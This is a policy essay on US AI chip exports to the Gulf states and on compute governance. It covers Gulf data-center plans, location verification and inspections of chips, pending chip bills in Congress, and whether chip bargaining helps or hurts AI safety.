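Saudi Arabia wants to become the third global hub for AI, after the United States and China. The Baker Institute (2026), a research center at Rice University in Texas, argues that the Gulf states already play a major role in developing and implementing AI. The evidence is stronger for implementation than for development. Dror Poleg charted Epoch's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models. The database doesn't include every model, so it could omit some Gulf work, but it probably wouldn't omit a model near the frontier.

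Two recent Gulf models, humain-m3 and the first version of K2 Think, were built on Chinese models. Humain's good results on Arabic benchmarks matter to Arabic speakers but are weak evidence of ability in programming or scientific reasoning. The company meant its earlier chat app to be the foundation for commercial products, according to Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*.

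An older Emirati model shows that chips are only part of the problem. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of its day. It has 180 billion weights, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens using Amazon's cloud. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

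The chips in G42's first license could repeat that run in about 30 hours at 40 percent of their peak performance. The UAE made a competitive model in 2023 without chips at home. Having them now won't be enough to make another, because it also needs researchers, good training data and a reason to spend billions of dollars on a model when it can download a strong one for free.

The claim is more plausible for hosting. Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. Together, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8 to 10 gigawatts, which would equal more than half of the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at the 99 sites Epoch now tracks worldwide. But other countries are building too, and the Gulf's share will depend on how much they have built by the time it finishes. Even if the Gulf ranked third as a host, its largest site would still mainly serve an American company.

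### Do Gulf sites extend the American lead?

The Middle East Institute memo that calls for "outscaling" China describes the Gulf as the main place for the United States to expand its computing power abroad, and as a precedent for other regions. The argument depends on more computing power producing a larger lead, but so far the relationship between the two has been weak.

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. The proxy is inexact because companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased models. Still, the American lead is short given that the United States has about seven times as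 much computing power as China.

Chinese developers can make up for having fewer chips by studying published research, training on the answers of American models and renting American chips abroad. Test scores also measure only the best model a country can make. The American advantage looks larger in how many people and companies each country can serve. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although lower prices in China explain some of the gap.

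Gulf sites add little to the American advantage in computing power. If 72 percent of a 50-million total is in the United States, the first phase of Stargate UAE equals about 0.7 percent of the American share. If that share grows 2.6-fold a year, it increases by that much in less than three days. A year of the reported UAE quota would equal about two weeks' growth. Restrictions on Chinese manufacturing probably do far more to preserve the lead. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

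This comparison would understate the value of Gulf sites if American developers ran out of places to put chips. The Carnegie Endowment found that how soon a data center gets power affects its value more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A site in Abu Dhabi that is ready now could then be worth more to OpenAI than a larger one in Texas still waiting for a grid connection.

### Do they drain capacity from the United States?

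Sending a chip to Abu Dhabi reduces American computing capacity only if an American data center had the electricity and space to run it. Both chips and sites with power were scarce in 2026, so chips sent to the Gulf probably displaced some American capacity, but less than the full amount sent.

Even if every chip sent to the UAE displaced one that would have gone to the United States, the effect would be small. The reported quota of 500,000 chips equals about 4 percent of estimated world sales in 2026, and four fifths of it was meant for American companies. G42's fifth would have been less than 1 percent of world sales, and G42 could have rented some of those chips to Americans. But the July 2026 rule lets G42 buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, so the displacement is now less certain to stay small. The UAE's matching investment in American data centers would offset some of the loss,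 if it keeps its promise to make it.

The United States gives up some physical control over chips when they are placed in the Gulf. In an emergency, Washington could order a data center in Texas to put military work first, and American utilities and police would be there to support the order. In Abu Dhabi, it would need the Emirati government's cooperation, and the site might not survive. A chip in the Gulf is therefore worth somewhat less to the United States than the same chip at home, even if an American company uses both.

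The same chips would make a larger difference to China. If China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, the first phase of Stargate UAE equals about 5 percent of China's total, and a year of the reported quota would equal about 25 percent. Under the November 2026 rule, Chinese developers could not legally rent anything close to that amount without an American license.

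## What do these deals mean for the governance of computing power?

The United States has shown in the Gulf that a government can put conditions on AI chips and that foreign buyers will accept them. This is the central claim of compute governance, the idea of steering AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. But the United States has mostly asked for investment, diplomatic support and weaker ties to China. The published terms do not require developers to test models before running them in Abu Dhabi, or limit the size of the models that approved companies may train there.

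### Why researchers proposed governing AI through chips

The fullest early case for the idea came from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, which makes them hard to control, but a chip is a physical object. The paper's argument rests on four properties of computing power:

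- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI, for example, could estimate the size of Stargate UAE from public evidence.
- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip.
- It is quantifiable, so a rule can set a threshold such as a TPP of 4,800.
- A few companies dominate the design of the chips, the factories and the lithography machines, so a government can control supply at a handful of points.

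Excludability has held up least well, because until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent it. Computing power is also hard to quantify, since a GB300 is worth 3.8 H100s on one measure and 2.5 on another.

Sastry and colleagues argued that control over chips could help governments see who is developing powerful AI (visibility), influence who gets to develop it (allocation) and stop those who break the rules (enforcement). Their examples included an international chip registry, workload monitoring that protects customers' privacy, and joint control over risky training runs. The co-authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable. They also warned about lost privacy, leaked commercial secrets and too much power in a few hands, and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

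Since then, governments have made the most progress on allocation. The Diffusion Rule's caps, G42's first license and Qatar's ceiling all limited how many chips a recipient could have. Visibility has improved somewhat because license holders must report to BIS, but BIS has no central chip registry and does not yet require location verification for exported chips. American chip rules have also had a narrower purpose, focusing mainly on China, while Sastry and colleagues were concerned with reckless or malicious AI development by anyone.

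### Four ways to control the same chip

The United States has used or proposed four instruments for controlling access to AI chips, and they differ most in what officials learn after a chip arrives.

| Instrument | What the government learns | What it can demand | How it can withdraw access | Burden on firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country caps (Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | How many licensed chips a country has, but little about their users | Assurances from the other government in return for a larger cap | Refuse sales above the cap, or lower it with a new rule | Moderate: large buyers need licenses and compete for one allowance |
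| Individual licenses with conditions (G42 and Humain, 2025) | The buyer, quantity and use, and often more through later reports | Almost anything the buyer will accept | Easily, by refusing or delaying the next license | High: G42 waited six months |
| Lists of named recipients (UAE, July 2026) | A good deal when a company applies, then only what the list requires it to report | A lot before listing, little until renewal | By publishing a new rule or letting an approval expire | Low for companies on the list |
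| End-use controls (remote access, November 2026) | Little, unless an operator applies for a license or someone reports a violation | That sellers and data centers investigate their customers | Immediately in law, even for delivered chips, but only if officials discover the use | Continuous: operators have to know their customers |

A country cap is the only one of the four that limits the total. BIS has removed the Diffusion Rule's caps, so no published rule now sets a maximum for the UAE.

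A list can include reporting duties that keep officials informed. BIS already has such a list for trusted foreign data centers, the Data Center Validated End User program. Its members must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). BIS could have put the same duties on G42 in July 2026. The loss of oversight therefore came from the terms of the UAE list, not from the use of a list.

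Lists do save officials' time, and BIS has little of it. Avellar and Grunewald describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology, and they don't expect the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 to be enough. An official who no longer has to read Microsoft's applications can spend more time on unknown traders in Dubai or Singapore.

End-use controls still apply after a chip is delivered, but they depend on information that BIS may not have. A data center that secretly exceeds the November rule's threshold files nothing, just like one that stays below it, so BIS cannot tell the two apart from filings alone.

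### How location checks work

Chips could supply some of the missing information themselves. Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key with which they can prove their identity. The think tank IAPS proposed in 2024, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, that regulators use location data to find missing chips and decide where to investigate. The method that researchers favor is a "ping":

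1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with its key.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometers away. The nearest part of China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to respond. A slow response is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or someone may have added a delay.

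Location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen, but not to reliably distinguish a data center in Johor from one across the strait in Singapore, or to show which building in Abu Dhabi a chip is in.

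Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data center business takes in $12.5 million in revenue about every 15 minutes.

### What the tests have shown

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that used 167 landmarks to place an older Nvidia chip within 270 kilometers of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. The researchers located a newer chip, the B200, to within 44 kilometers. These results are precise enough to tell most countries apart, but they come from very few chips,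 and the chips' owners were not trying to deceive anyone.

An owner might extract the key from a chip, leave a decoy to answer the pings and move the chip elsewhere. To prevent this, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from one chip to another. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two settings on 24 H200s. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised that to 100 percent.

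The program runs so slowly that it is hard to detect whether a chip has been moved. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a signal needs about 65 milliseconds, or 2 percent of that time, to travel from Abu Dhabi to Shanghai and back through optical fiber. If an owner could make the program run 2 percent faster, that would hide the move. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not established the method's security, and they also need to test many more chips at different temperatures and ages.

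False alarms are another unsolved problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the questions of how to limit them and whether the method can work for millions of chips or at sites that keep their systems off the internet. If BIS checked a million chips a day and one check in a thousand failed by mistake, it would get 1,000 false alarms every day.

Location checks also can't track a chip in a crate, because a chip must be switched on and connected to respond. Smugglers often divert chips while they are crated. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that these checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings "have received insufficient attention". It recommends combining them with physical inspections.

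In the Gulf, the main limitation of location checks is that a GB300 in Abu Dhabi will pass them even when a Chinese company is renting it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor examines how much capacity a cloud company has given each customer. These audits would address rentals directly, but they intrude more on the company's business than location checks do, and BIS does not yet use them to verify compliance.

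### Inspections and built-in limits

Inspectors can be fooled too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works, in addition to reading its labels.

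They also discuss asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. A fairly small sample can reveal a lot. If someone had diverted 1 percent of the chips at a large site, the chance that a random sample of 300 included at least one of them would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

At one American computing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the A100s and H100s each year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would already swap out 450 a year, so requests for 300 more would not be a great burden. (A GB300 in a liquid-cooled rack may be harder to remove, and an inspector could check the same sample on site.)

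Some proposals cover how a chip is used as well as where it is. The H100 already measures its operations, memory use and power consumption, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses adding circuits that would keep these within limits set by a license. That could stop an unauthorized training run, but making such hardware resistant to tampering would take more research.

New hardware also doesn't change the chips already in use. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip has the feature, older chips will still provide 38 percent of that power after one year and 15 percent after two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a government would have to find the older chips before it could modify them.

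### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Core42 seems to fit that description, but it is unclear whether Nvidia will count it as a neocloud.

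The tool covered about 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, roughly what the first phase of Stargate UAE can hold. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the company is also appointing a compliance chief, who will report to the board and to Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November and has since returned.

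The plan leaves Nvidia to police its own customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia could also drop its requirement at any time, unless Congress passed a similar one into law.

### The chip bills in Congress

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports it. By early December 2026 it was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to put in the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

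- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

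Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills on December 3, removing the last known obstacle in Congress. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he had not signaled support before. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years, so the measures have a good chance of passing. But leaders had not published the final text by December 4, and a year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure.

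The Chip Security Act is the bill that matters most for the Gulf. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers any advanced chip exported to a foreign country, according to the text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It would therefore apply to G42's chips even though G42 needs no license, and would restore some of the oversight that BIS gave up in July. The AI Overwatch Act's review of licenses could not affect sales that don't require a license.

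The bill leaves the Commerce Department a lot of freedom. On-site audits or inventories would satisfy it as well as pings. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, twice as long as in the original bill. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which could give a cheating owner time to prepare.

Local data rules could also affect how the department applies the law in the Gulf. A proposed amendment from June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) calls for Commerce to be flexible in countries that require data to stay inside their borders. Under the amendment, the department could also require companies to tell BIS when a check fails, but would not have to.

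Industry opposition has focused on feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its announcement two weeks later supports Foster's account.

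A more serious objection is that foreign buyers might distrust chips that report to Washington and turn to Huawei. China's internet regulator had already cited the tracking proposals against Nvidia's H20. The bill does not require a way to shut chips down remotely, and *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause against reading such a requirement into it. That may not reassure a government that distrusts American software in general. But Huawei has few chips to sell, so Gulf buyers are unlikely to give up Nvidia's over a location check.

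### The precedent in the Gulf

No other country in the region has received the UAE's terms. Israel and Qatar instead have ceilings, which Morningstar puts at a combined 200,000 chips. The other governments' requests are not public. The ceilings suggest that Washington now prefers to offer a fixed number of chips, as the Diffusion Rule did, but negotiates each number separately.

The UAE's move to A:5 may set a precedent. India had recently joined three of the four international export control regimes when it entered A:5 in 2018, while the UAE belongs to none. Other governments can now argue that an alliance with Washington and large investments should be enough to qualify, and BIS will find it harder to hold them to the older standard.

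Signing Pax Silica, the US-led declaration on AI supply chains, probably helps a government's case for getting chips, but it does not determine who gets them. Israel was among the first members in December 2025, and Qatar and the UAE signed the following month. The declaration is political and gives nobody a right to buy chips, and Humain got its first license before it existed.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is more commercial. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and security measures for foreign buyers. The government offers financing and diplomatic support for the packages it selects, which must still comply with export controls. Commerce is therefore responsible for both promoting and restricting the same exports. The program could also help security, because Commerce could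 make location checks and customer audits standard in every package instead of renegotiating them with each country.

### What control over AI models remains

The Diffusion Rule had also created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed it in November 2026. No general rule now requires a developer to get a license to copy such a model to a data center in Abu Dhabi simply because of its size, although controls on military and weapons uses still apply.

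The government can still intervene in particular cases. On June 12, 2026, while 4E091 was in the regulations but unenforced, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on July 1. A Lawfare analysis that October called the government's new approach a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. BIS can also tell a single company that a particular export needs a license, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in 2025, and the removal of 4E091 did not change that.

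This sort of control is fast and lets officials respond to a danger that no rule anticipated. But developers have little idea what will trigger it, and it sets no security standard for a data center before the weights arrive. It also requires a company that officials can order to act. Anthropic can switch off a service it runs, but neither Anthropic nor the government can recall a stolen copy or weights that a developer has published. Chips therefore remain easier to control than models, as Sastry and colleagues argued.

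### Does bargaining over chips help or hurt AI safety?

Trading chip access for commercial and diplomatic gains can weaken chip controls as a tool for safety. A safety rule would have to hold even when enforcing it hurt the government's commercial or diplomatic interests. After the United States released the H20 in the deal over magnets, other governments may reasonably expect a future safety restriction to be negotiable too. Each concession also uses up leverage that a later safety rule would need.

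On the other hand, safety rules would need large, known sites where someone can check what is happening, and the Gulf deals are helping to create them. Stargate UAE is easy to find, American companies are to operate it, and G42 has agreed to let American officials see who uses its clusters. Refusing to sell chips would have produced no such sites and might have led some buyers to turn to smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald add that export controls let governments test methods they could later use to verify compliance with an international agreement on AI.

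Monitoring sites helps only if they hold most of the computing power. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where they concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program. Even perfect monitoring in Abu Dhabi would not cover the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which by Epoch AI's median estimate had 2.6 times the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

The existing monitoring also collects different information from what a safety regulator would need. US officials want to know whether a chip is in the UAE and whether its user is Chinese, while a safety regulator would need to know how much computing power went into a training run, what the resulting model can do, and whether the developer tested it. An American company could train a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi without failing any of the US checks.

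Under an agreement between the United States and China, both sides would have to be able to inspect a site, because Beijing would not accept American officials' word for what happens there. The UAE has working relations with both, so it might be an easier place to try joint inspections than either country, but only if Washington were willing to let Chinese inspectors near the chips it has spent four years trying to keep from China.

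The commercial deals have therefore created places where safety rules could work, but not the rules themselves. BIS could add rules for G42 fairly easily while the company still wants its approval renewed. Before renewing it in April 2027, BIS could ask for inventory logs, location checks and audits of how much computing power each customer gets, and could require notice of very large training runs. The eight American companies have no such deadline, so BIS would need a new rule to ask the same of them.
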